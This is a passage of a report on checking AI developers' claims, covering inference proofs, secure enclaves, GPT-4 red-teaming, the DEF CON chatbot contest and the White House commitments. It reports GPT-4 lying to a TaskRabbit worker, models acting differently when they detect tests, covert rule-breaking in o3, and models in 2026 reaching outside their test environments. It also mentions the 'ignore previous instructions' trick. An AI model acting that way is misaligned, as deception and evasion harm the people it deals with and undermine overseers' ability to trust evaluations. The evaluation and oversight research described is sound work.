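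Researchers had applied a proof system to an even larger model, DeepSeek-V3, a year earlier. But *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) calls the process computationally intensive, and the software ran on ordinary processors rather than GPUs.

*Beyond Training* (September 2026), a review of ways to govern AI models in use, found that none of the four vendors it studied sold proofs of inference, and judged the overhead to be orders of magnitude too high for commercial use. Seventy times the normal cost is still far too much for every chatbot reply, but it is much less of an obstacle for an audit, which only has to prove the answers to a test. At Solberg's price of 6.4 cents per 4,096-token request, proving 1,000 answers would cost $64. FlashProve would need under three hours on one GPU for 1,000 questions of up to 1,024 tokens each.

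The two newest systems suit different tests. By default, a FlashProve proof checks a single token, the one the model rates most likely to come next. That is enough for a multiple-choice exam with single-letter answers, but not for a long reply to a dangerous request. FlashProve also has an option that checks every token of a stored reply, to a looser standard. It doesn't check random sampling, which chatbots normally use to vary their answers, and a reply the provider has cut short still passes.

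Sable's proofs cover the whole reply, including the sampling and the point where the model stops. However, the proofs are around 135 megabytes for a 4,096-token request, and each one reveals a little about the calculation. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so for now Sable is meant for open models.

Both systems also prove claims about a slightly different model from the one a company would normally run. Ordinary inference uses rounded decimal numbers, and the results can vary with the software and with how many requests the server handles at once. A proof needs exact arithmetic, so both systems convert the model to whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely token as the original 86.3% of the time. FlashProve's version differs from its original on 6.8% of tokens in one set of text and 9.4% in another. The effect on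 test scores can be small. Solberg's versions of two other models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on both a knowledge test and a mathematics test. But if a developer proved a score for the whole-number version and sold the ordinary one, customers would still have to trust that the two behave alike.

Anthropic wants users to be able to confirm that a reply came from the model they were promised, not from a cheaper one that a routing service substituted. The company demonstrated FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta has published, not on Claude.

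### Testing inside sealed hardware

Proofs of inference hide the model from the auditor, but the developer still sees the auditor's questions. A secure enclave can hide both. It is a processor with a secret key built in by the manufacturer, and it encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The processor also hashes the software it is running and signs the hash with its key, a step called attestation. The developer and the auditor each check the signed hash against the program they agreed to run. Only after that does the developer send in the weights and the auditor the questions. The enclave runs the test, releases the result to the agreed recipients, and shuts down.

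Enclaves add much less computing overhead than proofs. The usual estimate is less than 5%, though the 2026 pilot took this figure from an NVIDIA blog post and did not measure it. However, the auditor has to trust the hardware, and the chip's maker and the cloud company could break the enclave's protection if they worked together.

OpenMined tried the idea in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues used GPT-2 in place of a secret model and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of a secret test. The exercise took 28 minutes. Moving the files and running the test took just over one minute, and the participants spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

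In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first trial with real secrets. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, with unpublished prompts that no model had ever processed. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private prompts. Testing with private prompts may be more useful to the critics of 2023 than a proof of inference, because a model can't have memorised questions its developer has never seen.

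*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google's announcement, states that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical paper by Trask, Messing and colleagues qualifies this claim. Each side was supposed to inspect the other's code, or at least confirm that any hidden parts used only functions that can't send data out. Google's software for running Gemini contained too much proprietary code for this, so AVERI accepted some of it unchecked. Google also supplied the cloud and the service that signs and verifies the attestation, so AVERI relied on Google to vouch for the system meant to hide the test prompts from it.

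Attestation identifies the software in the enclave, but customers use Gemini outside it. Google could link the tested model to the public one by publishing a hash of the weights it tested and showing that its public service loads the same file. The paper doesn't describe this step or report how Gemini scored.

The trial ran on a single GPU. Larger models need many chips, and the 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between the chips could leak information about the model. Trask and colleagues name clusters of enclaves as their next goal, but they consider computing power a smaller obstacle than the legal agreements and code reviews that each test requires.

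## What could the outside testers of 2023 find out?

External red-teaming is much simpler than cryptographic proofs or sealed hardware. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts try to make it fail, and one group tested whether the model could spread by itself. In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House more testing of this kind, and in August over 2,000 people attacked eight chatbots at a hacker conference. These testers found many real faults, but they could say much less about the faults they had missed.

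### The experts who tested GPT-4

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, the month GPT-4 finished training and about seven months before its release. They worked mainly in 13 fields: fairness, alignment, trust and safety, disinformation, chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, economics, human-computer interaction, law, education and healthcare. The company chose these fields partly because earlier models had shown risks there and because users were taking an interest in them.

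OpenAI picked testers for their research or experience, and acknowledged in the system card that this biased the selection. Most had advanced degrees or industry experience, and typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries. OpenAI thought their backgrounds had probably affected how they tested the model's politics and values, and that its recruiting had favoured risks that academics and AI companies already worried about. It had also built and tested its safeguards mostly in English. A fault that mainly affected Swahili speakers could therefore have gone unnoticed even if nobody hid it.

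The experts used an early version of GPT-4 that followed instructions but had few safety measures, and later versions with safeguards still in development. OpenAI described these later versions as precursors of the one it launched. OpenAI tested the launch version internally on 10 March 2023, four days before releasing it.

Cybersecurity testers found that GPT-4 could explain some flaws in short programs but was poor at writing code to exploit them. It could draft convincing phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords) if the tester supplied background on the target. Weapons testers got useful information about equipment and suppliers but could not get the model to design new biochemical substances, and its longer answers contained more errors.

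A chemistry tester connected GPT-4 to a literature search, a chemical catalogue and other tools, and used it to find purchasable compounds similar to a leukaemia drug. When the tester ordered one of the proposed chemicals, the supplier insisted on a university or laboratory address, but the package arrived at the tester's home. OpenAI could not say whether the supplier had made a mistake or had known that the buyer was a university researcher.

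The card names 41 of the testers and adds that taking part "is not an endorsement of the deployment plans of OpenAI". Without that statement, a long list of outside experts can look like a list of people who approved the release. The card gave readers OpenAI's summary of the experts' findings, with examples OpenAI had selected. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024) makes the same complaint about red-teaming in general, that the public "knows precious little about how this work is conducted" or who does it.

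### Could GPT-4 copy itself?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) asked a narrower question, which was whether GPT-4 could make money, set up copies of itself on new servers and keep itself running without human help. Beth Barnes led the team, which later became the independent evaluator METR. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview with the magazine Asterisk, Barnes explained that the team members assumed nobody would try to stop the model because they wanted to prepare for the worst case.

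A language model only writes text, so ARC put GPT-4 inside a program that carried out its commands:

1. The program gave the model a goal and a list of actions it could take.
2. The model wrote out its reasoning and chose an action, such as running a piece of code or handing a subtask to another copy of itself.
3. The program carried out the action and added the result to the model's next prompt.
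4. The loop continued until the model finished or got stuck.

ARC had no good way to connect GPT-4 to the web, so a person browsed on the model's instructions. Testers sometimes picked the best of several actions the model suggested, or corrected facts it had made up, to see whether it would have succeeded without that weakness. Even with this help, ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, which makes the negative result more convincing.

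The best-known episode involved TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for odd jobs. GPT-4 messaged a worker to get a CAPTCHA solved, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 had been told to reason out loud, and wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. This one transcript is enough to show that GPT-4 could deceive a person to complete a task. Because a human was doing the browsing, the transcript doesn't show that GPT-4 could have hired the worker alone.

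OpenAI said that ARC could not fine-tune the model and never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems. On the day it released the model, OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could make a "reliable judgement" about the abilities ARC was testing for.

Barnes considered fine-tuning very important, since a model trained to refuse a task may still be able to do it. As a substitute, ARC corrected the model by hand, which could get it past a known mistake but couldn't show what it would do after training on a few hundred good examples.

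### How much did the missing access matter?

ARC's team soon got to test the launch version. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) gave 12 tasks to four agents, meaning language models connected to programs that carry out their actions. Two used the launch version of GPT-4, one the pre-release version, and one Anthropic's Claude. The tasks ranged from finding a password in a set of files to stealing a real student's login by email, with the student's consent.

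Of the 48 runs, nine succeeded and three partly succeeded. The best agent completed four tasks, and no agent completed any of the eight hardest. In one attempt at the phishing task, GPT-4 took more than a hundred actions. It researched the wrong person, built an unconvincing copy of a Harvard login page, and got stuck trying to find somewhere to host it. It also refused to continue ten times. A tester replaced each refusal with a sentence agreeing to go on, because the test measured ability, not willingness.

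The launch version completed a few more tasks than the pre-release version. This supports OpenAI's warning that a test of an early model may understate what the released one can do. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because each agent tried each task only once and the launch version could also process more text at once. Kinniment and colleagues still thought that casual users without fine-tuning were highly unlikely to get close to autonomous replication. They said their tests did not establish an upper limit on the risk, since someone could fine-tune the model or build a better program around it.

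A larger experiment measured how much a developer's further training can improve a model. METR (2024) ran versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks with the same simple agent program. The raw model, before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, succeeded on 5% of them, and the June 2023 version succeeded on 30%. The gain, 26 percentage points before the rates were rounded, was about as large as the one METR got by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best agent. METR's own improvements, such as better tools, added another 8 points, though that increase could have been due to chance.

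In 2023 ARC tested a version that already followed instructions, not the raw model, so the 26-point gap almost certainly overstates what ARC missed. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model and thought more work would have narrowed the gap. But the experiment shows that two models with the same name and the same initial training can differ greatly, so a test result is hard to use unless readers know exactly which version it describes.

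ARC's team also had its own reason to withhold details. In *Managing risks of our own work*, the team explained that it had removed complete transcripts and detailed accounts of the agents' strengths from its report because these could help people build dangerous agents. The creator of Auto-GPT, a popular program for running language models as agents, had said that the description of ARC's tests in OpenAI's system card inspired him. The paper by Kinniment and colleagues does refer readers to a collection of full transcripts, but the team did not release the agents' code. Outsiders could read what happened, but they would have had to build their own agents to repeat the tests.

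### Fifty minutes at DEF CON

The event in August 2023 was much more open. AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence ran a contest at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*, the participants included 220 community college students and held 17,469 conversations over two and a half days. Each session was short, as the headline of CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* indicates. An 11-year-old who had got directions to a volcano that didn't exist told CyberScoop that he had broken "like, probably seven AI".

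Contestants chose among 21 challenges and submitted conversations in which they thought a model had failed. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, count 2,244 people and 6,384 submissions, of which judges accepted 2,702, or 42% (the slides give 45.39%). Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024) reported a success rate of 15.5%, which is those same 2,702 as a share of all conversations, submitted or not.

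Success varied a lot by subject. These are the rates among submissions, from The Washington Post's *Hackers Competed To Uncover AI Chatbots’ Weaknesses. Here’s What They Found* (2024):

| What contestants tried to get | Accepted |
|---|---|
| Faulty mathematics | 76% |
| False geography | 61% |
| A hidden credit card number, or administrator rights on a fictional company's network | More than half |
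| False legal information | 45% |
| "Overcorrection", such as praising a minority group but refusing to praise the majority | 40% |
| A statement that one group of people is less valuable than another | 24% |
| An excuse for human rights violations | 20% |

The contest's most useful finding was how ordinary the successful prompts were. Telling a model to ignore its previous instructions, a well-known trick, failed all 580 times. Asking a question with a false assumption in it worked better. When a contestant asked how the world economy was affected by Qatar being the biggest iron producer, a chatbot described Qatar's large reserves of high-quality ore, though Qatar isn't a significant producer. A user who was simply mistaken could easily get the same kind of answer.

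The public could not learn from this which chatbot was safest. The organisers hid the models' names from contestants, and the published conversations carry no company labels. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), which reprints the report's summary, explains that some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied a model with extra layers of protection. An overall success rate therefore averages over very different products, and could not help a customer choose between them or a critic check one company's claims.

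The companies had agreed to take part only after the White House got involved. Sven Cattell, who founded AI Village, told CyberScoop that the organisers had "agreements that are more constraining than I'd like", and the reporter expected comparisons between companies to be off limits. Mislove (2023), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, a post from the White House science office, said that the companies would receive the data to improve their models, and that a full public report would come later. CyberScoop expected the report in February 2024, but it came out on 3 April, nearly eight months after the contest.

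Eight months later, OpenAI was already selling newer models. But the organisers released the conversations as well as a summary, which is more than OpenAI did with its experts' work. Other researchers could read the exchanges and disagree with the judges.

Outside testers would have found some outputs that people could reasonably disagree about. One contestant got a model to say that doctors have more value than people in other professions. Some judges counted this as ranking human beings, while others thought the model meant only that the profession was valuable to society. Even a clear transcript can't establish that a model failed unless people agree on what it should have said.

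### What a failed attack proves

If a tester gets a chatbot to leak even one credit card number, that shows its protection can fail, no matter how many earlier attempts didn't work. If no tester gets a number, the protection may be good, or the testers may have lacked skill or time, or used a different version of the chatbot.

The 580 failed attempts do not rule out that the trick occasionally works. If it works with probability p each time, independently, the chance of 580 failures in a row is (1 − p)⁵⁸⁰. This is still 5% when p is about 0.005, so the record is just about compatible with a trick that works once in 200 attempts. At that rate, a service that received a million such attempts could be tricked about 5,000 times.

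The attempts were also spread over eight models, or about 72 per model if divided equally. A trick that works 4% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 72 times in a row. The calculation also assumes that future attackers will do what the contestants did, but real attackers read about what failed and try something else.

A successful attack is also limited evidence, because it doesn't show how common the failure is. AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* described the 2023 contest as one "where you found single examples of the model behaving poorly". For 2024 the organisers instead asked contestants to write proper reports about flaws. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the new focus on process and rigour "a step in the right direction".

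CSET had argued in *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* that red-teaming is only one phase of testing, and that calling every kind of test "red-teaming" would leave a legal requirement wide open to interpretation. Friedler, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, also objected to treating the method as a complete answer. A developer could keep a promise of external red-teaming either by inviting a few people to type questions for an afternoon or by giving a skilled team the raw model and several months. A report of no serious problems is much stronger evidence when it comes from the second team, so a reader has to know how much time the testers had, what they could do with the model, and which version they used.

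### Testing early enough to fix things

Developers can reasonably defend private, early testing because testers find problems while there is still time to fix them. OpenAI added prompts written by its outside experts to the material it used to train GPT-4 to refuse, and used their findings to decide what its automatic tests should measure. Publishing a working method for getting weapons advice from the model before it had learned to refuse would have helped only people who wanted that advice.

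*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) studied the practice more broadly. The MacArthur Foundation, a funder of the research organisation involved, wrote in its summary, *Red-Teaming for Public Interest AI*, that red-teaming "can be more effective when it is shaping systems in development" than when the system is already built. ARC's experience also supports early access. ARC began work on versions with few safety measures, which ordinary users never got, and Barnes wanted testing even earlier, before a company trains a much larger model. She thought using a dangerous model inside the company could be almost as risky as releasing it.

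This is a convincing case for testing early, but it doesn't make an early test good evidence about the finished product. Every fix makes the released model less like the one the testers saw, and the launch version had also gained some abilities. OpenAI's safety training could have removed a fault the experts found, or only made it harder to trigger. To find out which, the same testers would have to repeat their attacks on the final version and publish what still worked. The DEF CON organisers accepted that security and intellectual property sometimes require testing in private, but pointed out that a model's creators then define and run the tests of their own claims.

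Secrecy also has less justification once the fault is fixed. A developer that needs three months to repair a fault has a reason to delay the testers' report by three months, but not to withhold it for good.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Barnes also warned in 2023 that a capable model might work out that it was being tested and give the answers that would get it released. Better access wouldn't fully solve this problem. She thought evaluators could rule it out for some models, because they didn't reason well enough about their own situation.

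Two studies from 2025 cast doubt on that assumption. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on the measure used for the lie detectors described earlier, where guessing scores 0.5. People scored 0.92. Both models and people did better on transcripts of an AI agent taking actions, the kind of test ARC had used.

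Schoen and colleagues found, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, that recognising a test changes what a model does. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. The model took fewer covert actions when the researchers increased this awareness in its reasoning, and more when they reduced it. They could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

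Neither study shows that GPT-4 held back when ARC tested it, and its clumsy attempts at phishing look like incompetence. For newer models, though, a clean result could mean that the model behaves well in general or only when it notices a test. Giving testers more time won't show which is true if every extra test is as easy to recognise as the last. Letting them read the model's reasoning would help, but a model can also recognise a test without writing that down.

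## What did the companies promise the White House in July 2023, and did they do it?

On 21 July 2023, a few weeks before the DEF CON contest, seven AI companies promised the White House that independent experts would help test their next models. They also promised to publish reports on those models, reward people who found flaws, and work towards sharing information about risks with governments. The promises had no deadlines or penalties, and each company could decide how much outside testing was enough. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found public evidence of external red-teaming at only four of the seven by the end of 2024.

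### The companies and the eight commitments

The first seven companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced a second group on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to 16.

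The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* contains the full text of the July version. In short, the companies committed to:

1. put models through internal and external red-teaming
2. work towards sharing information about risks with each other and with governments
3. protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders
4. encourage outsiders to find and report flaws
5. help people recognise AI-generated audio and images
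6. publish reports on what models can do, where they fall short and what they should be used for
7. prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
8. develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

The eight promises would not have made OpenAI disclose what it left out of the GPT-4 report. The public reports have to cover safety tests, significant limitations, effects on society and the results of adversarial testing (attempts to make the model fail), but not the model's size, its training data or the computing power used. A company could therefore keep all eight promises without providing the description of the training data that Ben Schmidt and Emily Bender had asked for.

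### What the wording left open

The document lists what red-teaming should cover but says little about how it should be arranged. The companies promised to give "significant attention" to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, the use of tools and control of physical systems, self-replication, and harms such as discrimination. They also promised to test every major public release within scope, "drawing on independent domain experts". But the companies decide which experts to use, which version of the model the experts see, how long they have access to it, and whether they can fine-tune it. The document doesn't define "independent", so it is unclear whether an expert whom the company pays and binds to confidentiality would count.

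OpenAI's testing of GPT-4 would probably have met this standard, even though the Alignment Research Center could not fine-tune the model or test the launch version before release.

The promise of testing by outside experts also applies only to public releases. If a company keeps a powerful model for its own staff, which was one of Beth Barnes's worries, it doesn't have to invite outsiders to test it.

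The commitment on public reports is the most useful of the eight for outside checking, though it is weaker than the document's introduction suggests. According to the introduction, companies have a duty to have their systems tested externally and make the results public. But the commitment lets them leave out tests of dangerous capabilities where publishing would not be "responsible". The company makes that judgement, so it could also hold back a result that was merely embarrassing.

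The company also writes the report, and the experts have no right to see a draft, correct it or publish their own account. Readers may therefore see only the company's summary of the experts' work, as happened with GPT-4. Still, the exception for dangerous capabilities doesn't cover the results of adversarial testing "conducted to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment", so on a literal reading the companies promised to publish all of those results.

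Rewards for finding flaws give outsiders more freedom, because they can choose their own tests and don't need an invitation. Companies can meet the commitment by setting up bounties, contests or prizes, or by adding AI to an existing bug bounty programme, which pays people who report security flaws. However, the commitment's stated aim is "responsible disclosure", which in computer security normally means telling the company privately and giving it time to fix the flaw before going public. The company decides what counts as a flaw. Bounty hunters usually have only the same access as any customer, so they face the limits of black-box testing described earlier.

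These reports are most useful for closed models. Michael Depp of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, pointed out that a company can fix a model behind an API for everyone at once. With a downloadable model, each user has to apply the fix, and a badly handled report may just show attackers what to try. His comment appears in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a collection of its researchers' reactions.

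Sharing information with governments is the vaguest of the four promises that bear on scrutiny. Companies need only "work toward" it. They promise to set up or join a forum for developing safety standards, but the forum is described only as something that "can" help members share information about new risks. They will engage with governments, civil society and academics "as appropriate". The commitments give no government the right to test a model or to receive specific documents by a set date.

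### Which models the promises covered

Where a commitment in the July document mentions particular models, it applies only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The document lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The promises about red-teaming and public reports therefore did not cover GPT-4, whose secrecy had started the argument.

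Tim Fist of CNAS pointed out that the promises also left out any later model that was only as capable as GPT-4. A company could release one with much weaker safeguards without having to publish a report on it. OpenAI also would not have had to call the experts back when it updated GPT-4, although the model's behaviour changed a lot between March and June 2023.

The document doesn't explain how to decide which of two models is more powerful overall, or whether "current" means July 2023 or the day a new model comes out. If it means July 2023, the clause covers more models as the technology improves, until it covers nearly every major release. If it means the release date, the clause never covers a company that always stays slightly behind the leader. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in its briefing *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*,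 read the clause as covering "the next generation" of models, which fits the July 2023 date better.

The White House changed the clause for the September signatories. Wang and colleagues report that the new version covers models more powerful than the company's own best existing model. This was an improvement, because under the July wording a company such as Cohere would have had to do little until it overtook OpenAI. But the clause still didn't cover smaller and cheaper versions of an existing model, even if most customers used those.

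### Guarding the weights

In the weight-security commitment, companies promised to treat unreleased weights as "core intellectual property", restrict access to people "whose job function requires it", and run a programme to detect insider threats. Bill Drexel of CNAS thought these precautions were essential because of China's history of industrial espionage, and worried that newer AI companies might not take the threat seriously enough.

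The same precautions make deep outside access harder. Casper and colleagues have since argued that auditors need white-box access. An auditor's job may well require it, but the document doesn't mention outside auditors here, and the company decides whose jobs require access. A company that refused to let a researcher see a model's internals could plausibly say it was keeping its promise to the White House. Secure enclaves and remote audits can reduce this conflict, but in 2023 they were not ready for a frontier model.

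Paul Scharre, also of CNAS, objected that the security promise was too weak. The White House announcement said companies should release weights "only when intended and when security risks are considered", which Scharre called "a gaping hole". Meta had released its Llama 2 models the week before, and an uncensored version of one of them appeared online within a day. The commitments thus let a company release its weights to everyone, including auditors and attackers, but give a company that keeps its weights secret a reason to turn auditors away.

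### First step or empty promise?

The White House called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Scharre agreed that the step was valuable and had to lead to binding rules. Fist considered the list of signatories meaningful even though it was short, because the seven companies included most of the ones with the expertise and supercomputers to build a frontier model.

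O'Brien and Miller (2023) noted in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, an Associated Press report, that some commitments called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. James Steyer, head of the non-profit Common Sense Media, told them that many technology companies had a record of not keeping voluntary pledges. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, made a similar complaint in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) and called for enforceable rules from Congress and federal regulators.

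Fist's own reservation was closer to what GPT-4's critics had meant by verifiability. He wanted the commitments paired with ways for companies to prove that they had met them, because a company can nominally do what it promised without doing it well enough to reduce a risk. A law with the same wording would have had the same problem, because a company could have satisfied it with a token test.

The promises had some legal force. Davis Wright Tremaine noted that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and has treated broken public promises as such. The FTC could fairly easily show that a company had published no report on a new model, but it would struggle to show that a company had failed to "work toward" sharing information.

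### The Frontier Model Forum and the executive order

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, within a week of the White House meeting. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum is a non-profit industry association through which the companies share information about risks, and it publishes technical reports on putting safety frameworks into practice.

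The Forum fulfils the promise to join a body that develops shared standards. It does little to help outsiders check a developer's claims, because its members are the developers and it has to keep some information confidential. Wang and colleagues would credit a forum with sharing information on risks only if it restricted who could join and what members did with the information. Such restrictions are sensible for details of a new attack, but they mean that companies can keep this promise in full without telling the public anything.

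On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that turned part of the information-sharing promise into a legal duty. Companies training the most powerful models had to report to the federal government on their training plans, the measures protecting their weights and the results of their red-team tests. The order did not require outsiders to carry out those tests or companies to publish the results. It would have let officials compare a company's reports with its public statements, which nobody outside the company could do before.

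The duty lasted less than 15 months. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Wang and colleagues note that the revocation did not undo the voluntary commitments, which were a separate arrangement.

### How the companies scored

On the first anniversary, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original companies what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. Wang and colleagues, whose own study is much more detailed, summarise the result as evidence of progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on sharing information, third-party reporting and public reporting.

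The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase from the document, and answered all of them for each of the 16 companies. They used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, not leaks or news reports. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers. The whole team settled the rest. Many of the disagreements came from the commitments' vague wording.

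The table shows the results for the original seven on the commitments that matter most for outside scrutiny.

| Company | Overall | Red-teaming | Information sharing | Rewards for finding flaws | Public reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Google | 77% | 67% | 75% | 50% | 86% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 33% | 75% | 100% | 71% |
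| Amazon | 67% | 33% | 75% | 50% | 86% |
| Meta | 67% | 67% | 75% | 50% | 71% |
| Inflection | 37% | 0% | 25% | 50% | 43% |
| Average of all 16 | 53% | 35% | 53% | 34% | 64% |

A company with a low score may have kept its promises without publishing the evidence, because public reporting was the only commitment that required companies to publish anything about their conduct. A high score doesn't prove much, because it rests on the company's own account. Anthropic, for example, received its point for external red-teaming by describing its work with outside biosecurity experts and taking part in the DEF CON contest. Readers can't tell from this how much access the biosecurity experts had, or whether they agreed with what Anthropic wrote about their findings.

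**Red-teaming.** Eight of the 16 companies showed evidence of external red-teaming, including four of the original seven: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Only Anthropic and OpenAI got credit for covering all the risks the document lists. Some of the zero scores are doubtful. For example, Wang and colleagues found "no relevant evidence" of external red-teaming at Amazon, but they note in the same table that Amazon reported using external red-teamers and did not give the results.

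**Public reporting.** The 64% average makes the companies look better than they were, because some of the seven questions were easy. All 16 companies described what their models could do, for example, which they would have done anyway to sell them. Only five reported safety evaluations, and only five gave the results of adversarial testing. Among the original signatories, only Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI gave those results. The promise to report publicly came closest to letting outsiders check a developer's safety claims, but fewer than half of the original signatories had visibly kept it.

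The study seems too harsh in scoring the promise to reward people for finding flaws. It gives one point for creating a bounty, contest or prize and another for adding AI to an existing bug bounty programme, although the document lets companies choose between them. All seven original signatories had done at least one, so on a literal reading they all kept this promise. It is less clear how much good the programmes did. Wang and colleagues cite research by Shayne Longpre and others which found that companies' rules for outside researchers were unclear and uneven, and researchers who fear a lawsuit may not look for flaws at all.

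Only Anthropic and OpenAI scored points on the commitment to share information with governments. Both had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, direct access to their models. Meta claimed it had met the commitment by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues disagreed, since governments can read public documents without any promise from Meta.

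The study's headline finding was about weight security, the commitment with the lowest average score. That score is probably the least informative, because companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in public. The average is 17% in the abstract but 22.9% in the results section. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which the introduction lists among the companies that scored zero but the results table gives full marks.

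The overall scores also need some care, because companies that don't make audio or images automatically received all four points for labelling AI-generated content. Anthropic got four of its 24 points this way.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. This gap doesn't show that the Forum made its members behave better. Companies could earn two of the 30 available points through membership itself, which accounts for about 7 of the almost 34 percentage points between the groups. The members also include the largest developers, which had more to report and more staff to write reports.

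The scores also can't show how much the promises changed what companies did. OpenAI scored highest, but it had used outside testers and published a system card for GPT-4 before making its promises to the White House. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require companies to publish a report, perhaps after six months, on what they did to meet each one. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists its commitments and matches them to its actions, but note that the page doesn't establish whether Anthropic met them.

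### What became of the commitments

The 2023 promises should still apply by their own terms. They were meant to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. Congress has not passed any, although state and EU laws now cover some of those issues. In practice, the US government has moved on to new voluntary arrangements.

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to Cameron (2026), *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, in Scientific American. This request is much more concrete than the 2023 promise to "work toward" sharing information. The administration completed a voluntary framework for the testing in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. But it had not published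 the framework by 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without the framework, outsiders could not know what the testing involved, so they would have learned little from hearing that the government had tested a model.

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Four of the original seven are on that list, but Amazon, Inflection and Microsoft are not. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

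- **Internal controls** monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and should stop it from hacking into other systems.
- **An internal team** checks that those controls work.
- **An independent external auditor or evaluator** assesses them as well.
- **An independent committee of the company's board** receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

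The accord fills two gaps in the 2023 document. It calls for an auditor to judge whether the company's safety controls work, whereas the earlier document called only for experts to help attack the model. It also covers training, not just deployment, which matters because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in 2026 in which models under test got into, or reached towards, systems outside the test environment. Bringing in experts before a public release would not necessarily have caught these incidents.

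In other ways the accord repeats the weaknesses of 2023. Each company hires its own auditor, which reports to a committee of the company's board and has no stated duty to tell the public anything. The Axios article *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the accord as formalising self-regulation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it but called it only "a start", much as the White House had described its own document in 2023.

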